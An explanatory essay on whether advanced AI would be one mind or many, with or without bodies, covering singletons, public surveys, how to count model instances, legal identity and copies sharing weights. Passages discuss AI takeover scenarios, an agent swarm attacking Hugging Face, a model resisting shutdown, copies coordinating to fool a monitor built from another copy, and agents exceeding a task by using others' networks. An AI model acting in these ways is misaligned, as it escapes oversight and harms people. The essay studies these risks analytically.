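# Whether advanced AI would be one mind or many, whether it needs a body, and what a single dominant AI would mean

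## Three separate questions about how advanced AI is organised

In most discussions of the future, advanced AI means artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on over 100 experts, uses a stricter definition, under which an AGI is a hypothetical system that matches or beats people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Both definitions cover only what the AI can do, so an AGI could be one program or many, with or without a body, and easy or hard to stop.

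Popular culture offers two pictures of advanced AI, a single mind that sits in a machine and runs everything around it, and an army of marching robots. Each picture combines answers to three questions: how many minds there are, whether they have bodies, and how many of them hold power over the rest. Someone who dismisses the robot army as silly has taken a position on bodies, but not yet on numbers or power. A few familiar cases show that these questions are separate.

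| Case | Minds | Robot bodies | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* | One | None | HAL, over one spaceship, until an astronaut disconnects it |
| Skynet, the military AI of the *Terminator* films | One, directing many machines | Many | Skynet, over most of the world, against a human resistance |
| The droids of *Star Wars* | Many | Many | Mostly the droids' owners and commanders |
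| A present-day swarm of AI agents in a data centre | Many running copies, often of one model | None | The company or customer running the swarm, so long as its controls hold |

Each row of the table is a simplification. HAL has no robot body, but it works the ship's doors and steers a small pod, which it uses to kill an astronaut. An AI without a body can still act on the physical world through equipment that people have connected to it. There are also other HALs. Mission Control runs two more HAL 9000 computers on the ground, and in the film a twin on Earth contradicts the ship's HAL about whether a part is faulty.

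In the third Terminator film, Skynet is software spread over thousands of servers with no central core, so one mind need not mean one machine. The Terminators it sends into the past work alone and out of contact with it, and the resistance reprograms one as a bodyguard. "One mind" in the table therefore means that Skynet gives the orders, more than that it is the only machine that can think.

The battle droids of *Star Wars* are the clearest example of how the number of minds is a separate question from whether an AI has a body. In their first big battle, a central command computer controls the whole army, a design their makers chose to save money. The makers later give the same droids a limited capacity for independent thought, so the army goes from one mind to thousands while the bodies stay the same.

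### One model, two conversations

The counting question arises in a more ordinary way with real systems. Suppose a woman in Leeds asks a chatbot to explain a letter from the tax office, and at the same moment a man in Lima asks the same model to plan a trip to Cusco. What do the two conversations have in common?

Copies of an AI model share the same weights, the stored numbers that make up the trained model. Bengio and colleagues describe weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Developers adjust the weights repeatedly during training. In ordinary use afterwards, the weights stay fixed, and anyone who holds the file containing them can copy it exactly.

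The conversations share almost nothing else. Each is a separate instance, meaning one running copy of the model with its own input and working memory. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains how this memory works. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it computes a "key", which works like an index entry for the kind of information present, and a "value", which holds the information itself. At a later token, the model forms a "query", compares it with all the keys so far, and pulls in the values whose keys match best. Even a model far smaller than today's leading ones uses many of these links to earlier text. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the next token after 100 tokens draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for each of the 100 positions), and each link carries 128 numbers.

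Attention links tokens only within a single conversation. The keys and values for the Leeds user's tax letter are stored separately from those for the Lima user's trip to Cusco, and each query is compared only with keys from the same conversation. Information from one conversation therefore doesn't reach the other, even though the same weights process both.

Even within a conversation, the model itself retains nothing once it has finished a reply, according to *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026). What people call its context is text that it processes again when the next message arrives. The same paper describes group chats in which several AI companions seem to talk among themselves. A program outside the models keeps the shared transcript, chooses which model replies next and sends it the text. So the Leeds instance could learn about Cusco only if a person or a program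 passed it the text.

Counting the hardware does not help much, because one chip can process both conversations in parallel, and a single conversation can move between servers, with one message going to New York, the next to Texas and a third to California. Beckmann and Butlin therefore separate the physical instance (a piece of hardware running the model) from the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation, wherever the computing happens). In engineering terms, the users in Leeds and Lima are undisputedly talking to two virtual instances of one set of weights. Philosophers disagree about whether the users face one mind or two. Chalmers, for example, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, links what we talk to with the thread of a conversation.

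### From instance to agent to swarm

Suppose the man in Lima stops asking for advice and tells the model to book the trip, and his software lets it search the web, fill in forms and pay. The instance has become an agent because it has a task and tools, and it acts over many steps. Bengio and colleagues add that an agent works with little to no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent in nearly the same way, but puts more stress on planning and on adapting when the outcome of a step is uncertain.

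Under both definitions, an agent may delegate tasks to other agents. The booking agent might start one agent to look for trains, another to look for hotels and a third to check the opening times at Machu Picchu. An agent that assigns work this way is a coordinator. The four together are a very small swarm, a group of agents that exchange messages and divide the work. Swarms can be far larger. CBS News (2026) reports in *What is an "AI swarm"?* that the one that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had roughly 1,200 agents.

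A swarm does not need a coordinator. In the CBS News article the AI safety researcher David Scott Krueger compares a swarm to a colony of bees, which share out tasks without orders from the queen. He adds that a colony may be better viewed as having a single mind. The comparison is helpful as far as it goes, and it brings the counting question back at the level of the group. It also has a limit. The bees in a hive are relatives, while the agents in a swarm may all run on exactly the same weights, which gives them a kind of sameness that no animal colony has. (They may also run on several different models. "Swarm" describes how agents work together and leaves open what they are made of.)

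Bengio and colleagues use the broader term "multi-agent system" for any network of interacting agents, including agents that compete. If the traveller's agent haggles with a hotel's agent, the two form a multi-agent system but hardly a swarm, since they have different goals.

This example involves no robot bodies. Embodiment, meaning a physical body with sensors and limbs, is a separate choice, and engineers can make it either way with the same general kind of technology. Bengio and colleagues describe vision-language-action models, which take in images and spoken or written instructions and return commands for a robot's motors. A manufacturer could put one set of such weights into a thousand robots and let each run its own instance, or it could control all thousand from one place. The makers of the battle droids faced the same choice, and you could not tell which option they took by counting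 the robots.

### Who holds power

Power needs its own vocabulary, because the number of minds doesn't determine how much they control. The usual starting point is "singleton", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed from set theory in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

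This definition covers more than computers. Bostrom's possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. He also allows for a singleton with no ruler in the ordinary sense. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to share the same values, or if a moral code spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and enforced it, the result could act as a single agency.

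A singleton can also contain any number of minds. It could include a huge variety of agents, each pursuing its own goals, as a liberal democracy does. An AI singleton might stay almost invisible in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions, for instance to guarantee security.

Bostrom's definition also requires a singleton to be able to prevent threats to its supremacy. HAL does not come close to meeting this requirement, and Skynet also falls short. Skynet controls most of a ruined planet, but in the future described in the first Terminator film, the human resistance destroys its defence grid.

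Writers on AI also call a world unipolar if one actor holds decisive power and multipolar if several do. The terms come from international relations, where they have a weaker sense. A unipolar system there has one state that is much more powerful than the others, but not necessarily unbeatable. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019) adds that the number of poles depends on alliances as well as the distribution of power. Two systems with the same distribution can have one pole or two, depending on who sides with whom, and a cluster of friendly agents can form a single pole. By that reasoning, ten equally strong AI systems would be one pole if they always acted together and several if they competed.

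Whether a world is unipolar or multipolar is a separate question from whether humans keep power in it, so the two terms should not be read as "dangerous" and "safe". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues against treating a single misaligned AI (one that does not pursue what people intend) as the central threat. On its account, the catastrophe to worry about is humans permanently losing power. Many AI systems of similar ability could collectively cause this while bargaining and fighting with one another.

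### Three meanings of "dominant"

The phrase "a dominant AI" runs all of these questions together, because people use it for at least three things.

A **dominant instance** is one running copy that directs the others. The coordinator that booked the trip to Cusco is a small-scale example. It directed three agents for an afternoon, and its user could have ended the arrangement by closing a window.

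A **dominant version** is one set of weights that displaces other models. If most hospitals, banks and ministries came to run the same model, that version would dominate even though no copy gave orders to any other. Most copies would have no information about each other, and the owner of the weights might still be able to withdraw them. Because the copies would share the same weights, a flaw in those weights could appear at once in every hospital and bank using the model.

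A **dominant system** is one AI that no rival AI, company or state can resist. It is the AI form of Bostrom's singleton. To become dominant, an AI would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines this more strictly as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by an opponent. A dominant system might consist of one instance or a million, and of one version or several.

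None of the three implies another. The claim that one company's model will win the market is about a version, so it doesn't establish that one AI system will rule the world. That conclusion also requires that the copies would act together for their own ends and that nobody could switch them off. Those premises may be true, but market share is not evidence for them.

The evidence on these questions varies widely in what it can establish. Surveys record what people imagine, which does not make it more likely to happen. Conceptual analysis can reveal an ambiguity, such as the one in "dominant", but cannot predict what engineers will build. Experiments can measure whether one agent or several do better, but only on the tasks and models the researchers chose. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face proves that something can happen but gives little indication of how often it will. Robot tests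 show what machines with bodies can do now. For a future dominant system, researchers have only models of competition and worked-out scenarios, whose conclusions are only as good as their assumptions.

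## What surveys show about how people picture advanced AI

When researchers ask the public what AI is, a minority of people mention robots. The size of that minority depends a good deal on the question.

The older evidence comes from *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), which reports an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to match the UK population. The 85% who had heard of AI were asked, "How would you describe Artificial Intelligence to a friend?" The question was optional, and 622 people answered it in their own words. Of those answers, 42% described computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding, and 25% (156 answers) mentioned robots.

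The paper's abstract overstates the data in reporting that 25% of people thought AI "meant robots". The figure counts people who mentioned robots, which would include someone who wrote that AI is the software inside phones and robots. These 156 people were 25% of those who answered, but only 14% of the whole sample. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*.

Cave and colleagues still regard robots as a less accurate answer than thinking machines. Many robots are not very intelligent, and an AI need not act physically. They worry that people who imagine AI with a body will think about killer robots and overlook problems such as biased algorithms.

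Respondents in the same survey read a short definition of AI as computer systems, then rated eight statements about the future, including one that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. 44% had come across this idea before. On a ten-point scale, 30% rated it towards the likely end and 16% towards the unlikely end. The statement doesn't specify whether those computers would act as one or compete with each other, so the survey offers some evidence about how people think of AI's body and power, but none about how many minds they imagine.

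### Robots, chatbots and other first thoughts

Since then people have been able to talk to an AI themselves, and US adults now think of chatbots more often than robots. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. Asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI and language models. In the full list of answers, less than 0.5% named AI agents (Pew Research Center, 2026).

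The 8% includes both people who mentioned robots and people who named films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. An answer of "HAL 9000" would therefore count, although HAL has no robot body, so the share who thought of an actual robot may well be smaller.

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and give a reason. They recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, a paid-survey website, in twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. Software grouped the 11,790 usable answers by similarity of meaning, and the researchers then merged the groups by hand into twenty. The most common comparisons were to tools and brains (10% each), search engines (9%), and assistants and robots (8% each).

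| Survey | Who answered | What they had to do | Answers involving robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and colleagues | UK public | Describe AI to a friend | 25% of 622 answers (14% of the full sample) |
| Cheng and colleagues | US adults, 2023–24 | Complete a comparison | 8% of 11,790 answers |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Name the first type of AI that comes to mind | 8% of 5,119 people, including science fiction |

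The 25% and 8% in the last column come from different countries and different questions, so they don't establish a decline. People describing AI to a friend can mention several things, while Pew asked for only one. Pew first asked its question in 2026, so there is no earlier American figure for comparison. The newer numbers do show that robots are not the leading image in the United States, where people named chatbots more than three times as often. British answers have probably shifted in the same direction, but these surveys can't confirm it.

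Some evidence even points the other way. Cheng and colleagues asked people the same question month after month, and the share comparing AI to a robot tended to rise (the correlation with time was about 0.7, across only twelve monthly points). Comparisons with a friend, a teacher or an assistant also rose, while those with a computer fell. I think people who chat with a machine start to describe it as someone rather than something, and "robot" is a familiar word for a machine that is someone. A respondent who called AI "a robot that tries to think" may have had a chatbot in mind.

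It is hard to tell from these answers whether people picture one mind or many, because the wording "AI is like ..." already invites comparison with a single thing. None of the twenty groups of answers is for comparisons with a team or a crowd. The closest comparison to one mind that runs everything is an all-knowing god, which made up about 1% of the answers.

Press images of AI are also more varied than their reputation suggests. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025) covers 818 images that six German print outlets ran with articles about AI in 2019 and in 2022–23. Humans were the dominant figures, ahead of robots. This doesn't refute the common complaint about menacing robots in the news, because that complaint is often about Britain and a narrower subject. According to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), many British news outlets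 illustrated stories about AI safety with the Terminator.

### Where the humanoid image comes from

The Royal Society's report summarizes discussions at four workshops with more than 150 experts, among them AI researchers, historians, journalists and film scholars. It is not a systematic review, but its explanation of why people picture AI as humanoid is plausible. People in the West tend to think of humans as the most intelligent animals, so they give human form to other intelligent beings they imagine, including gods and angels. They also imagine machines doing human jobs. In the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus is served by golden attendants, and in *Star Wars*, C-3PO works as a translator and diplomat. Film and television also need bodies on screen, and an actor's is the easiest to film.

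The image persists for commercial reasons. Studios approve films that resemble earlier successes, and editors short of time use stock pictures that readers will recognise. The theme of rebellion is as old as the word "robot", which comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), where the robots destroy their masters. Japanese fiction also tends to give AI a body, but often a friendlier one. The best-known example is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat.

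Novelists don't need actors, so they have more often imagined AI without a body. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, a single AI lives in a mainframe computer and presents itself as several personalities, male and female. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, many benevolent AIs called Minds run a whole society.

These reasons for the humanoid image all concern audiences, budgets and habits of thought, so they would apply just as much if no engineer ever built a capable humanoid robot.

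### What specialists expect

Specialists have long complained about the robot picture. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, criticizes headlines in which Stephen Hawking warns of the rise of robots. He argues that such headlines can make three mistakes at once, by suggesting that the danger lies in machines becoming conscious, turning evil, or being robots. His own worry is about a very capable AI whose goals differ from ours, which he thinks could do harm with only an internet connection. He rejects the robot body in the popular picture but keeps the single mind, since his example is one AI rich and clever enough to pay or manipulate many humans.

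Other specialists do not all share that assumption. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, whose *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* appeared in 2021, wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, roughly one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The researchers then divided up the probability among five accounts of what had happened, plus "other":

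- A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of taking over the world.
- Several AIs, which training has accidentally made influence-seeking, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, and humans die out or lose all influence.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
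- Humans fight a war that developments in AI have made worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. So the single takeover, by far the most discussed of the five, did not stand out. Individual researchers disagreed widely. The middle half of the answers on the single takeover ran from 5% to 20%, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Their confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

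Specialists gave each of the five scenarios a mean probability between 15% and 18%, so the two scenarios with several AIs together received 30% to 36%, about twice as much as the one with a single AI. I would not conclude from this that specialists expected many AIs rather than one, because the list has twice as many scenarios with several AIs, and people tend to spread probability over whatever options they see. It is also unclear from the descriptions whether a thousand copies of one model would count as one system or a thousand.

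Sixty-nine percent of the respondents had lowered their estimate for the single-system scenario since their first year in the field. They may have moved away from picturing advanced AI as one mind, but Clarke and colleagues point out that these researchers may simply have come to think something else would go wrong first.

The survey has other weaknesses. In an online discussion, one of its creators acknowledged problems with whether the scenarios were mutually exclusive and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The survey's definition of catastrophe also included cases where humanity suffers from using too little AI. The researchers surveyed answered more than two years before ChatGPT came out, when hardly anyone had worked with AI agents.

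Even with better wording, the results would leave out the futures in which AI goes well, because every answer assumes a catastrophe. Those futures might contain one system or millions. A specialist's probability is also still a belief. It deserves more attention than a first association with the Terminator, but how AI is organised will depend on what developers build and what customers, governments and rivals do with it.

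### "Swarm" and "hivemind"

In 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, CBS News gave people a new image of AI with its explainer on the "AI swarm". Pew's figures suggest that the public hardly thinks of agents when it thinks of AI, so many readers may get most of their picture of agents from the word "swarm".

There is a good case for "swarm", since it is plural and suits agents that divide up work without a leader. But in ordinary speech swarms consist of insects or, more recently, drones, so a reader may imagine small flying bodies where there is only software. Insects also swarm by instinct, while agents work on tasks that people have set, on computers that a company runs. A reader who pictures insects may forget to ask which company that is.

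Metaphors like this can affect how people want a problem handled. Cheng and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who read about crime as a virus infecting their city were more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment than those who read about it as a beast. "Swarm" may have a comparable effect. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could give two groups the same account of an incident, using "swarm" for one group and "1,200 copies of a program" for the other, and ask both who should be held responsible.

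"Hivemind" is a stronger term because it means that the many agents are one mind. In *Star Trek*, the Borg, a race of cyborgs, share their thoughts directly. Copies of an AI model have to pass each other text, so a group of them looks more like a large office with a message board. But the bees in Krueger's comparison also exchange only signals, as do the cells of a human brain, so anyone who objects to "hivemind" has to explain what a single mind needs beyond signals between its parts.

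## When many copies of a model count as one mind

Communication between parts is one candidate for what makes them a single mind. Copies of a model communicate if they can affect one another while they work, but they can also have four other things in common. They share weights if they run on the same stored numbers, and memory if each can draw on what the others have seen and done. They share goals if success for one counts as success for all, and control if one person or program can direct and stop them all.

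A person's body, mind and motivation go together, but in AI they can be separate. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* (2025) illustrates the human case with the mountaineer Reinhold Messner. Nobody who reads that Messner reached the summit of Everest asks whether his body, his mind or his motivation got there.

| Case | Weights | Memory | Goals | Control | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
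| Isolated chats | Same | Separate | Same habits, different tasks | One developer, many users | None |
| Swarm with a message board | Often the same | Separate, plus the board | One task, if the agents stick to it | The operator, sometimes through a coordinator | Text |
| Fleet that merges its experience | Same, with updates from every copy | Pooled at each merge, separate in between | Shaped by the same training | Whoever runs the training | Through the weights |
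| Human company | A different brain for each employee | Separate, plus files | Partly shared, through pay and loyalty | Managers and owners | Speech and text |

Identical weights are neither sufficient nor necessary for a group to act as one. Two copies of a model, one chatting with a user in Leeds and the other with a user in Lima, have the same weights but little else in common. A company's employees share no weights, yet the company can sign a lease, sue a supplier and build an airliner. Identical weights do make copies think alike and make the same mistakes, whether or not the copies communicate.

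Goals are the easiest of the five to misjudge. Two instances negotiating for a buyer and a seller may have the same trained habit of doing well by their own client, and that habit sets them against each other. In an old story, Francis I of France says he and the emperor Charles V agree completely, because they both want Milan. Copies share a goal only if they work toward the same outcome, regardless of which copy brings it about.

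Copies of a model that share a goal might be able to coordinate without communicating. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the two fence. A real fight is hard to produce because whatever guides the right hand knows too much about the left. Something similar could happen if a developer uses one copy of a model to check another. Each copy can predict the other by working out what it would do itself, so the two may coordinate. This only works if the copies recognise that they are in the same situation, and in practice each has a different prompt and has read different text. Kulveit reports no experiment on this, though he guesses that researchers could already run one.

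### The weights, the instance, the conversation or the character

Philosophers have proposed several answers to where an AI's mind would be, if it has one, and these answers imply different numbers of minds for the same two chats.

If we count by weights, copies of a model running in Leeds and Lima are one AI. Kulveit thinks this is probably the usual assumption in AI safety, where people ask whether "the model" might copy itself out of a data centre. His title refers to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Someone can cut down one tree and leave the rest standing, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth.

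Beckmann and Butlin list three objections that Chalmers makes to this way of counting. First, weights are abstract and could exist without anyone running them. Second, they stay the same through a conversation, while whatever the user is talking to takes in new information. Third, one set of weights behaves so differently across contexts that no single description of its beliefs and desires fits. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* gives the example of a model trained to write code in some contexts and critiques in others, with a different kind of reward for each. If the model can tell the contexts apart, it may be more useful to think of it as two agents. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* quotes a 2025 passage in which Murray Shanahan describes a view that ties selfhood to the underlying model but treats each of the model's simultaneous instances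 as "a separate candidate for selfhood in its own right".

Counting by virtual instance gives two AIs, one for each conversation. Derek Shiller, whose argument Beckmann and Butlin summarise, recommends finding the relevant pattern of processing before asking which machines run it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports Chalmers's argument that a pattern spread over several data centres can still be real. He compares it to an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on many machines around the world but is still real, and the shopper can rely on finding the same things in it.

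The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing in a chat lasts long enough to be a mind. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that the only links between one step of the computation and the next are the transcript and the similarity of the weights, and that these links are too weak. He calls the apparent conversation partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) adds that Birch compares this illusion to the way people see purposes in animated triangles moving around a screen.

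Beckmann and Butlin reply with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that its internal activity already represented "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, and that this plan shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. So at the line break, the instance held a plan that was not yet in the transcript.

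This is good evidence against the idea that a chat is only a transcript, but it doesn't quite refute Birch. Beckmann and Butlin also note that when a conversation moves to another server, the operator usually doesn't send the internal state along. The new server runs the same weights over the transcript and rebuilds a nearly identical state, including any plan for a rabbit. The transcript and weights are therefore enough to determine the state, as Birch's description implies. It is still disputed whether a mind can survive being repeatedly rebuilt, and no experiment on Claude can settle that.

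Chalmers counts by conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition of a "thread" as a series of instances, each of which receives the conversational history of the one before. A thread can continue even when the company switches the user to a different model halfway through. Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which one human body has a work self and a home self with separate memories, and he leans toward counting by memory rather than by body.

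This view is hard to apply when the model changes mid-conversation. Beckmann and Butlin imagine the company switching models after Claude has written "His hunger". The new model receives those two words but not Claude's plan, and finishes with "grew into a lifelong habit". They conclude that the conversation has had two minds in succession. Congdon goes further and imagines two models taking turns to write one token each. He expects the result would still read as coherent, although he hasn't tested it, and he doubts that a thread would then pick out anything longer than a single token.

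The last option is to count characters, such as the helpful assistant that a developer trains a model to play. According to *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, many instances and even different models can contribute to a single character as a conversation develops. Kulveit thinks developers could probably move a character to another model by training that model on enough examples of how the character talks.

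There is evidence that the characters a model plays have a stable basis inside it. Lu and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged each model's internal activity for each role. In Google's Gemma 2 27B, four directions in a space with thousands of dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. In the other two models, it took 8 and 19. Along the main direction, teachers and librarians are close to the ordinary assistant, while ghosts and demons are at the far end. These findings make characters easier to identify and compare, but they don't establish that any of them is a mind.

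Suppose the same polite assistant appears in two chats, one in Leeds and one in Lima. Counting by character gives one AI if both chats share a single character, and two if each chat has its own performer of the same role. Beckmann and Butlin take both possibilities seriously and accept that there may be no single correct way to count.

### Why the law has to count

Courts may have to decide whether many copies of a model count as one mind. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, some of them consult a service built on GPT-7, and a group of small, cheap Qwen agents examines the router and nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. By then the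 Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody will take responsibility for the Claude instance that approved the route. It is unclear whether the eighteen Claudes should count as one suspect or eighteen.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity. "Thin" identity means tracing each action back to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity means sorting the AIs themselves into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent whose behaviour it is supposed to change. They think the law will need both, because owners often can't predict or watch everything their agents do.

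The paper's argument for thick identity uses the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then happily confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them, so the law has to treat the pair as one. The number of agents depends on how their goals fit together, and having identical genes (or weights) isn't enough to make them one.

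The same question affects safety policy. Developers worry that an AI might resist being switched off because it can't achieve its goals once it is off. Arbel and colleagues point out that if all instances of a model share a goal, closing one conversation doesn't threaten that goal, because other instances will keep pursuing it. If each instance has its own goal, closing its conversation amounts to shutting it down. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly to reduce this kind of resistance. That may not help much if the agent that might resist is an instance rather than the weights.

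Existing rules mostly avoid the problem by assuming a single agent. Srinivasan (2026) argues that the liability frameworks now being developed for AI agents make this assumption, but that real deployments split a request among specialised agents, often from different companies.

*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes a proposal by Arbel and colleagues for a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and a collection of AIs would run. An A-corp could hold money and computing power, and a court could confiscate both. The AIs in charge would therefore have a reason to give authority only to AIs that share their goals, and badly organised A-corps would go broke. Over time, each surviving A-corp should behave like one agent with one set of goals, whatever is going on inside it.

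This approach is attractive because the law would create a countable unit, which avoids the philosophical problem of discovering one. But while competition might make the goals inside each A-corp coherent, it wouldn't stop two A-corps from having the same goals. A thousand A-corps run by copies of one model could behave like the twins who don't mind which of them goes to prison, and a regulator would then count a thousand companies where there was really one agent.

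### How many copies there could be

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes how to measure the amount of AI by estimating the computation it performs, without counting individuals. The same approach can roughly estimate how many copies of a model a developer could run on the hardware it used for training. The figures below are illustrations and don't describe any particular company.

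When a model processes one token, each of its N parameters (its weights) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so running the model costs about 2N operations per token. Training costs about 6N per token, because working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computing again. Training on D tokens therefore takes 6ND operations. Hardware that finishes the job in T seconds performs 6ND/T operations a second, and if it then switches to running the model it can produce

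(6ND/T) ÷ 2N = 3D/T tokens a second.

N cancels out, so the answer doesn't depend on the size of the model. For 15 trillion training tokens and 90 days of training, the formula gives about 5.8 million tokens a second. If each instance writes 50 tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone talks, about 116,000 instances can run at once.

The real number could be well above or below this. It could be lower because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train, and long conversations need extra computing. It could be higher because a large developer owns more hardware than it uses for one training run, and agents spend part of their time waiting for a web page to load or a program to finish. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on one of its internal platforms. That is about a quarter of the illustrative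 figure, so it is plausible that a developer could have a hundred thousand copies at work.

### Pooling experience through the weights

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that copies of a digital model can learn together in a way that people can't. Suppose a thousand copies are each trained on a different set of documents. Each copy computes how its weights should change to fit its own set. A program averages those changes and applies the result to all the copies, so every copy's weights then reflect all thousand sets, even though it was trained directly on only one.

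Hinton compares this to a group of 10,000 people where everyone knows something as soon as one person learns it. Human brains can't do this because no two are wired the same way, so the strengths of one person's connections would be useless in another person's head. A teacher has to put what she knows into sentences, and her students have to work out how to change their own brains to match. Digital copies have identical wiring, so they can share connection strengths directly. Beren, a blogger on AI, compares this to how bacteria pass genes directly to one another as well as to their offspring.

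Developers already routinely do what Hinton describes when they train a large model on many chips at once and combine the results. But only copies in training share their learning like this. The instance in Leeds can't learn from the Lima conversation this way until the developer trains an update on it and releases that update. Most copies that people use today therefore learn from each other much less than Hinton's comparison suggests.

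A developer could close this gap by training the model on everything its copies do. The extra computing would be manageable. For a model with N parameters, producing a token takes 2N operations and learning from it once takes another 6N, so the fleet would need four times as much computing, and the hardware that ran 116,000 copies would still run about 29,000.

The bigger obstacle is that bad lessons would spread as easily as good ones. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model also expressed anti-human views and gave violent advice when asked about things unrelated to code, while versions trained on secure code did not. If a few copies picked up a habit like that and what they learned was merged into the rest, the next update could change the character of every copy. A few crooked employees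 couldn't change everyone else in a human company that quickly.

The copies would also remain separate between merges. If they merged every night, a copy in Leeds would not know in the afternoon what a copy in Lima had learned that morning.

### How much the copies could tell one another

Copies usually exchange messages as text, which carries little information per second. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits. At 50 tokens a second, an instance writes at most about 850 bits a second.

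The internal state behind those words is far larger. In Llama 3 70B, the keys and values for a single token come to 2 × 8 × 80 × 128 = 163,840 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is about 2.6 million bits, or about 150,000 times the size of the token itself.

Beren expects AGIs to send each other their internal states instead of text, at terabytes a second, compared with about a word a second for people. He concludes that communication would be almost effortless for a large group of AGIs, so they could avoid much of what slows down large companies.

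That conclusion is too quick, because the size of the state is a poor guide to how much text leaves out. An instance with the same weights can rebuild another's state from its full transcript, just as a new server does when a conversation moves. So text at 17 bits a token can already carry everything, provided the receiver has the same weights and reads all of it. (If the weights differ, sending the raw state doesn't help, because keys and values only make sense to the model that computed them. A swarm built from several companies' models has to use text or invent some other common code.)

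Reading capacity limits how much the agents can share. A swarm of 1,200 agents, about the size of the one that attacked Hugging Face, would write 60,000 tokens a second if each agent wrote 50. For every agent to know everything the others know, each would have to read 1,200 times as much as it writes, or 216 million tokens an hour. Sending internal states instead of text would save some of this work, but each agent would still have to search a growing body of information for whatever mattered to its own task.

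Large swarms of copies are likely to share summaries, as large companies do, so each copy would know only part of what the others know, even with unlimited bandwidth between them. The copies in a small group could instead give one another full access to all their keys and values. Every new token in any copy could then draw directly on everything the group had read, so the copies would be more like one instance writing several texts at once than like separate instances.

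### How far apart the parts could be

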